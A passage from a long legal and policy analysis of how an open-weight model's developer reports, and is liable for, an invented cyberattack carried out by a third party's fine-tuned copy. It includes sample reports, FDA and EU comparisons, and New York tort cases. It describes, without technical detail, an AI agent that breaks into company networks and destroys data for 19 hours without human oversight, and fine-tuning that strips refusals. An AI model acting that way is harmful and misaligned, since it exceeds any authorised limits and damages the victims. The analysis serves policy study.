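A could also test a similar public model or try to recreate B's version from its training data, but neither is a close substitute. Recreations can differ from each other even when the data and settings are the same. In one comparison by Fraser and colleagues, changing only the random seed produced harmfulness scores as far apart as 0.73 and 0.82. If A has the resources, it should make several recreations and report the range of results. A public variant trained on different data can show what fine-tuning A's model might do, but not what B's fine-tuning did. A provenance test can confirm that the variant descends from the same original, but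 not that it behaves like B's version.

### Why the result doesn't settle "materially contribute"

B started from A's weights, so the results in all four cells of the table depend on A's work. The comparison can therefore measure what B added to A's model, but not what the attack would have looked like without A.

How much A's model contributed depends on what B would have done without it. If B would have had no model to fine-tune, A's contribution was essential. If B would have fine-tuned a rival's open-weight model and succeeded 50 times in 100 instead of 52, publishing A's model made almost no difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models partly for this reason. The state laws don't specify which comparison to use. For reporting, comparing A's model with no model seems more natural, since the definition concerns what this developer's work contributed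 to the incident. Comparing it with rival models would let every developer of an open-weight model point to the others.

The contributions also don't have to add up to 100%. In the invented results, A's model already carried out the attack in 30 of 100 attempts with the customer's tools, and B's changes raised that to 52. The contributions of A, B and the customer all look material.

The hardest case would be one in which the original model succeeded once in 100 attempts and the modified version succeeded 52 times. A could argue that the skill came from B, and an official could reply that B's fine-tuning built on abilities A's model already had, such as reading code, planning and using a command line. Running more attempts wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what "materially" means. It also wouldn't determine who must pay, since courts apply their own rules on causation.

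## Making inquiries and writing the statement of limits

Developer A can't honestly report that it doesn't know who modified its model until it has tried to find out. Neither the state laws nor Governor Hochul's memorandum specifies how hard it has to try. The US rules on medical devices offer the closest detailed answer, because manufacturers also have to report harm involving products they no longer control.

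### What a device manufacturer has to find out

A company that makes insulin pumps, for example, has 30 days to report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that one of its pumps may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The report must contain all the required information that is "reasonably known" to the company. The rule is 21 CFR 803.50, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. It treats three kinds of information as reasonably known:

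- information the manufacturer already has
- information it can get by contacting the hospital, importer or other person who first reported the event
- information it can get by analysing, testing or otherwise evaluating the device

This definition covers facts that the manufacturer doesn't have but could get, so a manufacturer can't leave out what the hospital would have told it just because it never called. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. If it can't complete the report, it must explain why the information is incomplete and what it did to obtain it. In effect, the rule requires a statement of limits, which Hochul's memorandum only permits. If the manufacturer later obtains the missing information, it must file a supplemental report.

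FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers*, calls for a "good faith effort" when making inquiries. This includes at least one written request, more effort for more serious events, and a record of every attempt and reply. FDA doesn't set a number of attempts, but calling a hospital when nobody can answer doesn't count.

FDA also addresses cases where the manufacturer can't get the device back, which resembles A's position if B won't hand over its weights. FDA can't force a hospital to return a device, but it doesn't think a manufacturer may reasonably close its file for that reason alone. The manufacturer can still look at similar events and at the device's history and manufacturing process. Likewise, A can test its original model, review its pre-release safety tests and look for similar attacks.

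Adapted to A's position, the standard would be roughly that A reasonably knows a fact if it already has the fact or could get it by asking someone it can identify or by testing a model it holds or can access. The severity of the harm should determine how extensive A's inquiries are. An attack that causes $1.2 billion in damage justifies writing to every host that runs A's model, but a complaint about a rude chatbot doesn't.

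### Where the comparison with devices fails

A hospital usually has no reason to hide from a pump manufacturer, and it has reporting duties of its own. But A could make every sensible inquiry and still learn very little, because B's customer has strong reasons to hide from A and B may fear a lawsuit. An official should therefore judge A by the questions it asked, not by how many were answered.

The time limits differ too. A can't finish a proper investigation in 72 hours, so the standard has to apply in stages, with quick inquiries before the first report and slower ones before an amended report.

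A pump also carries a label and usually a serial number, whereas anyone can rename a file of weights or merge it with another. A may have to spend much of its first week establishing whether the model is its own. FDA requires a manufacturer that receives a report about another company's device to forward the report with a letter explaining that it didn't make the device. A could do the same if its tests indicated that the model was somebody else's.

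If a fire destroys a pump, the manufacturer can examine only other pumps like it. A, by contrast, still has an exact copy of the model that B started from and can run it as many times as it likes. "We could not examine the product" is therefore a weaker excuse for A when the missing fact concerns the original model.

The last difference is that A's report may be the only one the state gets from a company in the chain. Under FDA's guidance, a company that reprocesses a single-use device for another patient becomes its manufacturer and takes on all of the original manufacturer's duties, including reporting. B probably has no duty to report in New York or California.

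### The Cyber Resilience Act's staged reports

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements such as software and connected devices, is a better guide to timing. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its full technical requirements apply, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting platform is already running (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It isn't clear that a file of weights alone counts as such a product, so the Act is more useful here as a template than as a rule that binds A.

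Manufacturers have to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three stages:

| Stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Notification, with general information and an initial assessment | 72 hours after becoming aware |
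| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

The stages let a company say very little on the first day without seeming evasive, because everyone expects a fuller report later. New York requires only the 72-hour report and makes amendments optional, so A has to create the later stages itself by promising an update on a particular date.

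The deadline for a final report on a vulnerability doesn't work for downloaded weights because it relies on the manufacturer being able to fix the product and send the fix to its users. A can publish a safer version of its model but can't install it on the machine that runs B's copy. If the deadline depended on a fix reaching the modified copies, it might never arrive. The one-month deadline for severe incidents would suit A better because it runs from the previous report.

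In the attack, B's customer used the ability to write code and plan that A had deliberately given its model. Nobody broke into the model, so the attack also isn't a typical exploited vulnerability.

The Act's treatment of open-source software stewards is more helpful. Stewards are organisations that support open-source projects without being the manufacturer, and ENISA says they must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. By analogy, A could owe a full account of the original model, which it built, and a more limited account of B's fine-tuning, which it had no part in.

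### Inquiries for the first 72 hours

A could work through the following inquiries in order, starting when it first has a reasonable belief that the incident is reportable.

1. *Search its own logs.* A stops any automatic deletion, then searches its paid services for the attacker's network addresses and the name of the model. It also asks its safety staff about earlier alerts. This checks that the model isn't running on A's own servers, a possibility that OpenAI took days to recognise in July 2026.
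2. *Write to the hosts.* A asks every host that runs its model under licence to preserve its logs and search for the model's name, and gives a date for a reply. It also asks the site that distributes the weights what download records it keeps.
3. *Search public model pages.* A looks for models that name its own as their parent, then for models descended from those. It saves copies of relevant pages, because an uploader can delete them. It also puts a notice on its own page asking anyone who recognises the model's name to get in touch and keep their records.
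4. *Write to any modifier it can name.* A asks which version the modifier started from, what it changed, who ran the result and what logs still exist.
5. *Ask the victims.* A requests the exact name and version of the model, how the agent reached it, and an extract from the logs.
6. *Run a provenance test.* If A can send prompts to the suspect model, it tests whether the model descends from its own. If it can't, it records why. Either way, it starts testing the original.

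A company with enough staff would make several of these inquiries at once. If A doesn't yet have a name to search for, it should call the victims first.

A should contact hosts early because their records may be deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. A should ask a host to preserve its logs before arguing about whether the host may share them. Hosts also often know more than the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests using hosts' counts of downloads and queries to track open models, since the developers may be poorly placed to do so.

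Questions for the victims need to be precise. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but most of the systems asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. A victim that has filled in such a form may know more than the form shows.

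A shouldn't put too much weight on finding nothing in a search of its own alerts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is presumably higher for models that the developer doesn't run, since it has no monitors on them.

A also needs to log each inquiry, with the date, the person it contacted, the question and the reply. FDA staff may inspect and copy a device manufacturer's log, so the manufacturer has good reason to keep it accurate. FDA also recommends recording who decided whether the event was reportable.

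### The four required items

A can use each of the four items that New York and California require to avoid a misunderstanding.

The first item is the date of the incident. A should give the date of the attack and the date it learned of the attack, and state the source of each. If the attack lasted several days, a range is more accurate than a single date.

Next, A has to explain why the event qualifies. A list of the legal elements is more useful than a general statement that the event was serious. For the catastrophic-risk test, A would address the damage, the lack of human supervision and its own model's contribution separately, and say how good its evidence is for each. A can be sure about the damage and unsure about its model's contribution without weakening the case for reporting.

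In the short plain statement, A should describe what the agent did before discussing who changed the model or who was responsible. A can put the longer statement of limits in an attachment.

A can answer "no" to the question about internal use, and should add that the agent seems to have run outside its systems.

### Further items

Researchers have proposed more detailed reports. The template by Sidhu and colleagues covers the model's name and version, how people were using it, who was harmed and what probably contributed. The person filing the report marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and marks the report as initial, follow-up or final. Ezell and colleagues want reports to include the exact version of the model and the whole system, settings such as the random seed, and a description of every tool the agent used. They also want developers to keep a log of changes to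 their models and supporting software.

Neither proposal was designed for models that a third party has altered. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has no field for a model's ancestry or for changes by outsiders. It also defines the end of an incident as the date the system returned to normal, which A may never learn for a copy it doesn't control. The change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would contain A's changes but not B's.

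A report on a modified model therefore needs a few more fields:

| Field | What A enters | Why an official needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The release B started from, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Investigators must test the right original |
| Ancestry | Every known model between A's original and the one in the attack | Somebody other than B may have made the important change |
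| Known changes | What each modifier did, and who told A | It separates evidence from guesses |
| Who holds the logs | The company or person with each set of records, and any deletion date | The state may be able to get records that A can't |
| Confidence | Known, estimated or unknown, for each claim | A reader can see which claims may change |

A should list both releases if it can't tell which one B used. Similarly, when a manufacturer can't tell which of its devices contributed to an event, FDA asks for a separate report on each.

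Each claim in the report needs its own confidence label, because a single label for the whole report would hide how much A's confidence varies between claims. For example, A may know that the attack took place, have only an estimate of the loss, and have no idea who ran the agent.

The field for logs may be the most useful to an official. Developers don't usually promise to trace their models after release. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's clearly mentioned downstream attribution. NVIDIA described watermarks in its models' outputs, and Microsoft described a monitoring tool for applications. Neither would obviously show who fine-tuned a downloaded model. If A can't identify B, it can still tell the state which host or victim might hold the missing evidence.

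### A sample first report

In the March 2027 timeline, B came forward on the second day, but the sample below assumes the harder case in which it didn't. On Tuesday 2 March at 10:00, the victims raised their damage estimate to $1.2 billion, and one of them sent A an extract from its logs. The model's name appeared in the extract as "a-large-2.1-ops7", and the entries showed the agent working for 19 hours without a message from a person. All the names and results are invented.

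> Developer A filed this first report with the New York Department of Financial Services on Thursday 4 March 2027 at 16:00. From 24 to 26 February 2027 (known, from the victims' investigators), an AI agent broke into the networks of several companies and destroyed data. A learned of the attack from a newspaper on 1 March and believes that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The victims put their losses at $1.2 billion (estimated; A has not seen how much of this is property damage). In one victim's network, the agent worked for 19 hours without a message from a person (known). A does not know whether anyone supervised it elsewhere. The agent probably used an altered copy of A-Large 2.1, whose weights A published on 14 September 2026. The log names the model "a-large-2.1-ops7", which A never released. The name suggests a modified copy of A-Large 2.1 (estimated), but anyone can choose a file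 name. A attaches the fingerprint of its original file. The incident did not involve internal use, as A has found no sign that the agent ran on its systems. One victim holds the full log of the agent's activity in its network, and whoever ran the agent, or that person's host, may hold its instructions. A has neither. A does not know who altered the model, what they changed, whether there were other models in between, who ran the agent, whether the original could have carried out the attack, or how much its own model contributed. On 2 March, A searched its service logs for the model's name and for 14 network addresses that the victim supplied, and found no match. That day it also wrote to the two hosts that run A-Large under licence. One searched its records and found nothing, and A has asked the other to reply by 9 March. On 3 March, A searched Hugging Face and found 212 models that name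 A-Large 2.1 as their parent, none with the name in the log. It then put a notice on its own page asking anyone who recognises the name to make contact. It also asked the victim that day for its full log, and the victim expects to decide by 10 March. A has not run a provenance test, because it has no access to the altered model. In A's tests before release, the original completed 4 of 20 simulated break-ins, and A attaches those results. A has begun testing the original with tools like those in the log, but has no results yet. It will update this report by 2 April, or sooner if it identifies the modifier.

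A doesn't need a document this long to comply with the New York Act. But most of the extra text lists things A had to do anyway, and a lawyer could assemble it from the inquiry log in an hour or two.

A's lawyers would want to remove the pre-release result more than any other entry, because it suggests that the original model already had some skill at breaking into computers, and a victim's lawyer would notice it. But without that result, A's statement that it doesn't know whether the original could have carried out the attack would be misleading, because A has evidence on that question.

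### The amended report

Of A's inquiries, the notice on its page is the one that works. An engineer at B recognises the name and writes to A on Monday 22 March. B supplies its weights four days later. A sends the state a short update naming B on 2 April, and files the fuller amendment below once it has test results.

> This amended report, filed on Friday 16 April 2027, replaces only the following entries. *Why it qualifies.* The victims now attribute an estimated $1.05 billion of their losses to destroyed data and equipment, and the event still qualifies. *Version and ancestry.* Firm B says that it downloaded A-Large 2.1 on 11 October 2026 and fine-tuned it directly. On 1,000 prompts, B's model gave the same next word as the original 640 times and as the closest unrelated model 450 times. A regards the descent from its model as known. *Changes to the model.* B says that it used about 4×10^24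 operations to fine-tune the model on records of network maintenance, including security tests. A has not seen the data. A's licence permits fine-tuning. *What the changes contributed.* In a copy of one victim's network, the original succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and B's model in 52, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 35). The original could therefore carry out an attack of this kind without B's changes. These figures are estimates because A rebuilt the agent's tools from the victim's log and had to guess some of its instructions. *Who holds the logs.* B has its customer's account details, but it deleted the customer's prompts and outputs after 14 days under its usual policy, before it saw A's notice. *Remaining limits.* A does not know who B's customer is or what that customer told the agent to do. A asked B for the name on 23 March and 6 April. B declined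 both times, but says that it will answer a request from the state.

The amendment corrects the impression that the original's role was still an open question, even though this hurts A. It also lets the state follow up, since an official can ask B for a name that A couldn't get. B's deleted prompts probably can't be recovered, but B could have saved them if A had found B by 10 March. This is a good reason to post a notice on the first day rather than the second.

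The state doesn't require A to file this amendment. The FDA requires device manufacturers to send a supplemental report within 30 days of getting new information, and asks for only the new or corrected parts. A uses the same format and files the amendment 25 days after B's message, having warned the state in the meantime.

### A poor version of the same report

A could also have filed the following on 4 March. It has the same facts available as the sample first report.

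| What A writes | Fault |
|---|---|
| "As a developer of open-weight models, A has no visibility into how third parties use or modify them." | Boilerplate ignorance. The sentence would fit any incident. A had a model name, two hosts to ask and a victim with logs. |
| "An unaffiliated third party added the capabilities that caused this incident." | Blame without evidence. A had not seen the altered model, and its own tests suggested that the original had some of these capabilities. |
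| "A tested the model thoroughly before release and judged its risks acceptable." | Silence about tests not run. A omits the 4 successful break-ins and doesn't say that it has tested neither the altered model nor the original with the agent's tools. |
| "The incident resulted from an unauthorised modification of the model's weights." | Unknown changes described as unauthorised. A didn't know what the changes were, and its licence permits fine-tuning. |

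The sentences about visibility and testing could be nearly true, which makes them harder to challenge than a plain falsehood. An official would have to know about the hosts and the earlier test results to see what was missing. The claim that someone else added the capabilities carries more legal risk, because the state's ban on misleading statements excuses an error only if A made it reasonably and in good faith.

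An official who reads "unauthorised" might also turn to the part of the incident definition on unauthorised changes to weights, which doesn't apply to this attack. A company might choose the word just because it disapproves of what happened. "A did not know of the change" would be accurate and mean nearly the same thing.

### A test for claimed limits

An official who receives a statement of limits could ask five questions about each fact that the developer says it doesn't know:

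1. Does the statement identify a particular missing fact about this incident?
2. Who would probably have that fact, and did the developer ask them in writing?
3. Could the developer find out by searching its own records or testing a model it holds?
4. If records are missing, did the developer delete them after it had reason to keep them?
5. Does the rest of the report avoid claims that depend on the missing fact?

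A claimed limit is probably real if the developer has good answers to all five questions. A's first report does fairly well because it names the missing facts, gives dates for A's inquiries and doesn't blame an unknown modifier. On the third question, A hadn't finished testing the original, but two days was too short for that, and A gave a date for an update. If A still reported no results in June, the official should stop accepting the explanation.

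The poor report fails the first question because it doesn't name any missing fact. It also fails the last, because A claims both that it can't see what modifiers do and that it knows what this one did.

OpenAI would have failed the third question on 17 July 2026. It honestly did not know who had broken into Hugging Face, but it could reasonably have found out from logs it already held.

An official can't check every inquiry, but can check one or two with little effort. For example, the official could call the host that hadn't replied and ask whether A wrote to it on 2 March. Developers that expect such calls are less likely to invent inquiries.

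### Whether the permission rewards not looking

The obvious objection to Hochul's sentence is that it gives companies a reason not to investigate. An investigation may show that the company's own model was to blame, while the memorandum seems to let a company that hasn't investigated write only that it doesn't know. New York's deadline strengthens this incentive because it depends on what the developer has learned.

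A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Let c be the cost of investigating, p the chance of finding something damaging, and L the extra loss that the finding would cause, for instance in a lawsuit. Let F be the penalty for not investigating, and q the chance that the state would impose it. If A considers only these costs, it will investigate only when

c + pL < qF.

Suppose that the investigation costs $200,000 and has an even chance of finding something damaging. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Even if the state were certain to impose it, A would investigate only if L were below $1.6 million. A's lawyers could easily fear a larger loss from an attack that did $1.2 billion in damage. Also, q may be close to zero unless A's safety framework promised an investigation.

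This calculation leaves out some reasons to look. The tests might show that the original couldn't have carried out the attack, which would help A in court. More importantly, L is smaller for a published model than it first appears. Anybody can download A's original, so the victims' experts can run the same tests even if A doesn't. Not testing would only keep a bad result out of A's own files. Not looking at internal alerts and emails could conceal much more. A shouldn't assume that ignorance will protect it, though how courts would use its findings is a separate matter.

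Under the device rule, a manufacturer gains little by not asking questions or running tests, because facts it could have obtained that way count as known. It must also list the steps it took, so anyone who reads the report can see if it took none. FDA generally considers a manufacturer aware of an event as soon as any employee is, so managers can't protect themselves by keeping bad news from the people who file reports.

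It's less clear how often regulators punish companies for failing to investigate. The trade magazine MD+DI describes a $92.4 million settlement with Endovascular Technologies, in which nine of the ten charges arose from its failure to report more than 2,000 adverse events to the FDA. That penalty was for not reporting events, so it doesn't show that a company would pay nearly as much for a lazy investigation.

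Penalties may not be the best answer. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to address the risk, or when reporters get some legal protection. In aviation, people can file confidential safety reports with NASA, and regulators offer limited immunity to encourage voluntary reporting. FDA's rules offer milder protection, under which a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. New York could offer similar protection to a developer that lists its inquiries honestly, without protecting it from liability for the attack itself.

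If a stricter duty to inquire required A to search all its logs after an incident, A would have a reason to keep fewer logs. The device rule only partly deals with this, because it applies only after the manufacturer has learned of an event. Bommasani and colleagues recognise the problem when they say that reporters must be equipped to monitor for the events they have to report. A would therefore have to decide in advance which records to keep, and give its reasons if it keeps very few.

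Hochul's permission therefore seems reasonable if the developer has to describe the inquiries it made. New York's office could largely achieve this by adding a compulsory question to its form about what the developer did to find out. An honest developer could answer in a few lines, while one that did nothing would have to admit it or lie to the state.

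## Who is liable for harm done by a modified model

The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations, so the companies that lost $1.2 billion in the attack can't use it to recover their losses, even if Developer A's report was late or misleading. They have to rely on older negligence and product liability law, much of which courts developed in cases about machines.

### What the RAISE Act leaves to other law

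Section 1424 of S8828, in the New York State Senate's text, makes the Act's duties "cumulative" with duties under other law and preserves existing rights and remedies. This means A can't defeat a lawsuit just by showing that it reported on time.

Section 1427(3) also preserves an argument for A, since a large frontier developer may still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm. A can therefore report the attack as one pertaining to its own model and later blame Firm B in court, though the court would still judge that argument under ordinary law. The provision mentions only large developers, but nothing in the Act prevents smaller ones from making the same argument.

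A breach of the Act might still come up in a private lawsuit. New York courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself. They would probably hesitate here, because the legislature ruled out private suits, and a late report can't have caused an attack that was already over. If the same agent attacked other companies a week later, those companies would have a better argument, because a prompt report might have led to a warning.

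### Whether the victims can get the report

The Act's exemption from New York's public-records law applies to requests from journalists and the public, not to lawsuits. The victims don't need the state's copy because they can demand A's in discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange relevant evidence. A judge could order the victims to keep it confidential, but probably wouldn't let A withhold it.

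The legislature could have gone further in the RAISE Act by limiting the use of incident reports as evidence in private lawsuits, as Congress has in other fields. Under the federal law on medical devices, private litigants generally can't use a hospital's incident report as evidence unless whoever made it knew it was false, though manufacturers' reports don't get this protection. Congress also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits.

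If the victims asked the state for its file, the state could try to claim a privilege for confidential official information. New York's highest court recognised that privilege in *Cirale v. 80 Pine Street Corp.* (1974), a case about a steam-pipe explosion, but required the government to show why disclosure would harm the public interest.

A can keep its lawyers' advice private, and usually any tests it commissions only for the lawsuit, but not the underlying facts. A report required by statute is also hard to describe as prepared only for litigation, and the same is probably true of A's log of inquiries.

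### Whether a statement of limits helps or hurts

Under the rules of evidence, the victims can generally use A's own statements against it, but A can't usually offer its own report as proof that the report is true. The victims could therefore show the jury the line about the original model completing 4 of 20 simulated break-ins. To prove that it wrote to two hosts on 2 March, A might have to have the employee who wrote to them testify.

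An accurate statement of limits still seems to help A more than it hurts. The victims would probably find the break-in tests in discovery anyway, and omitting them from the report would then look like concealment. A developer that wrote "we do not yet know what the modification contributed" can blame the modifier later if the evidence supports it, but one that wrote in March that a third party had added the dangerous capabilities will have trouble defending itself once tests show that its original model already had them.

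The report does establish when A learned things. If A knew on 2 March that a dangerous copy was circulating and warned nobody until April, its own report would help prove the delay.

Not knowing what B changed isn't a defence in itself, either. To argue that B's changes caused the harm, A needs evidence of what they were. By saying it doesn't know, A also admits that it can't yet prove its best defence. A may be able to get the evidence through the lawsuit, because it can bring B into the case and demand B's records, including the customer's name, which B refused to give when A merely asked.

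### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the victims have to show that A owed them a duty of reasonable care, that A breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. One well-known test of reasonable care, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose that a $5 million safeguard would have cut the chance of a $1.2 billion attack by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $6 million, so A looks careless for omitting the safeguard. But if modifiers can easily remove it, it might reduce the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit is then $1.2 million, and omitting the safeguard looks reasonable.

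This doesn't fully clear A, because A could also have kept the weights private. That would have stopped B from making its version, but it would also have denied hospitals, researchers and small firms the use of the model, a loss that a jury would struggle to quantify.

A's best argument in New York may be that it owed the victims no duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns and one surviving gunshot victim sued the manufacturers, alleging that careless marketing had fed an illegal gun market. The Court of Appeals held that the manufacturers owed them no such duty, partly because several parties stood between a manufacturer and a victim. B, which altered the model, and B's customer, which ran it, also stand between A and the victims. The victims could reply that no licensed dealer stands between A and its downloaders, and that A alone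 chose to let anyone have the weights.

New York also limits negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), the Court of Appeals rejected claims by businesses that lost income when a building collapse closed nearby streets but suffered no physical damage. Destroyed data and equipment account for $1.05 billion of the losses in A's amended report. The remaining $150 million may be unrecoverable if it consists of lost sales at companies whose own systems were undamaged. A would also argue that data isn't property for this purpose.

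In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, as an unsupervised cyberattack does. He would also let victims of such behaviour take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. If the model had been modified, though, someone would still have to decide which company the behaviour suggests was careless.

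### Product liability

A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Victims don't, in principle, have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but a New York court judging a design considers whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the test for negligence.

Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), one of the suits Ramakrishnan cites, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That defendant had built the whole app and ran it for its users, whereas A published a file for free and ran nothing. Strict product liability normally applies to businesses that sell or otherwise market products, and Ramakrishnan says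 it may not cover activities such as open-source release. Negligence has no such limit, which is one reason he prefers it.

### The moulding machine and the meat grinder

If a model is a product, A can raise the defence that somebody else substantially modified it. The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the moulds. The buyer, Plastic Jewel, cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a cord. Gerald Robinson's hand went through the hole and the moulds closed on it. A jury found Reed-Prentice 40% responsible and Plastic Jewel 60% responsible.

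The Court of Appeals threw out the verdict against Reed-Prentice. It held that a manufacturer isn't liable, in negligence or strict product liability, if someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's control and the alteration is the proximate cause of the injury (a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible). The court considered foreseeability irrelevant when a buyer deliberately bypasses a safety feature, even though there was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew how Plastic Jewel used its machines. It added that manufacturers don't have to make safety features impossible to defeat or trace a product through every later owner.

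*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limits the defence. Hobart sold a meat grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning against removing it. It later learned that many buyers were taking the guards off, and from 1962 it put warnings on new machines. In 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had been working at a grocery store for about a week, caught his hand in the grinder, which no longer had its guard.

The Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when the modification would defeat a claim that the design was defective. It reasoned that a tamper-proof machine may be impossible to build, while a warning about a foreseeable modification often costs little. The duty to warn can also arise after the sale, if the manufacturer learns of a danger then. But a warning makes no difference to someone who already knows the danger, and the court left Hobart free to argue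 this. A jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to Liriano's employer, and a later trial considered Liriano's own share.

### Applying the cases to removed safeguards

If B's fine-tuning had removed the original model's refusals to write attack code, those refusals would resemble the gate, and B would resemble Plastic Jewel. A would quote the passage about tracing products, which makes almost the same complaint A has about having to follow published weights. A would add that nobody knows how to make a tamper-proof model, since every model in the TamperBench trials failed against at least one modification.

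The comparison with Reed-Prentice is weakest on causation. Robinson's injury depended on the hole in the gate. In the invented test results, A's original model, with its refusals still in place, succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, and B's version succeeded in 52. If the unmodified model could have carried out the attack, the alteration looks much less like the cause of the harm. If the original had failed every time, A's position would be far closer to Reed-Prentice's.

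There is also an exception that could matter more for open-weight models than for most machines. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the Court of Appeals let a claim continue over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built it to work without the guard. A published its weights so that people could alter them, and its licence permits fine-tuning. The victims would argue that A therefore invited modification. A could reply that it invited people to fine-tune the model in general, not to remove its safeguards. That reply would be stronger if the licence prohibited removing them.

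*Liriano* is probably of limited help to these victims. Liriano needed to know that the grinder should have a guard, but a warning that the model could break into computers wouldn't have deterred B's customer if it intended the attack. Only B and the hosts could have used a warning. If A had published its break-in results and advised modifiers to test for hacking skill and check their customers, B might have sold its version more carefully, but the victims would have to prove that B would have followed this advice.

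The machines differ from the model in other ways too:

- *Scale.* The hole in Plastic Jewel's gate endangered the workers at one machine. Anyone with B's file can copy it and run it anywhere, so one modification can harm people who never chose to be near it. This is a reason to expect more care from A before release.
- *Recall.* A manufacturer can offer to repair or buy back an old grinder. A can't recall its weights. It can still put a warning on its download page and write to the hosts, so the duty to warn after a sale could make sense for A even though a duty to repair would not.
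- *Cost of prevention.* A sturdier gate makes only one machine less convenient. The one precaution certain to stop modification is not publishing, and that takes the model away from every legitimate user.

The overall fit is decent for the design claim and rather poor for the warning claim. New York law might not govern every lawsuit, since a nationwide attack would give many victims a reason to sue elsewhere. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite a 1995 Ohio decision under which failing to design against foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect.

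### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. In the sample reports, A published its weights in September 2026 and B downloaded them in October, so the old directive probably governs A's original model. Whether the old directive covers software is disputed. The new directive would govern B's version if B first offered it after 9 December, so the two companies could face different rules for the same attack.

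The directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Companies can't claim under it. It would therefore cover almost none of the $1.2 billion. If the agent had also wiped customers' family photographs, those customers might have a claim.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. According to Hacker and Holweg, the new manufacturer isn't liable for a defect in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This limit on liability is hard to apply to an AI model, because fine-tuning can change all the weights and no part of the model file corresponds to a particular skill, such as hacking.

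The directive uses the threshold for substantial modification in product-safety rules, where those rules set one. Hacker and Holweg argue that the threshold should come from the AI Act, so that any new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. B is neither under the Commission's one-third compute test. But Hacker and Holweg would treat fine-tuning on risky data, or changing weights to bypass refusals, as substantial even when it uses very little compute. B's records of security tests might qualify as risky data.

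If no safety rule sets a threshold, the directive treats a change as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes or increases the hazard. This gives A a reason not to study what a hostile modifier could do. If A does study it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it has foreseen the modification, and the modifier is less likely to become a manufacturer in its own right. A developer that never considered the possibility could more easily argue that the change was substantial. A court could avoid rewarding that developer by treating its poor risk assessment as evidence that the original product was defective.

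The original manufacturer remains liable for a defect that was there when the product left its control, even if there is now a new manufacturer. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from either. The directive also makes cases easier to prove. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it doesn't. In technically complex cases, they can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant needs evidence to rebut these presumptions, which is another reason for A to keep an exact copy of its original.

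#### Free and open-source software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This exemption most clearly covers a volunteer who publishes a small fine-tune. If a company later builds that fine-tune into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defect.

A would have trouble using the exemption. It charges nothing for its weights, but a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services is arguably acting commercially. A's licence is another problem if it forbids some uses, because the directive describes open-source software as freely usable and modifiable. B isn't exempt because it sells access to its version.

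#### National law in the EU

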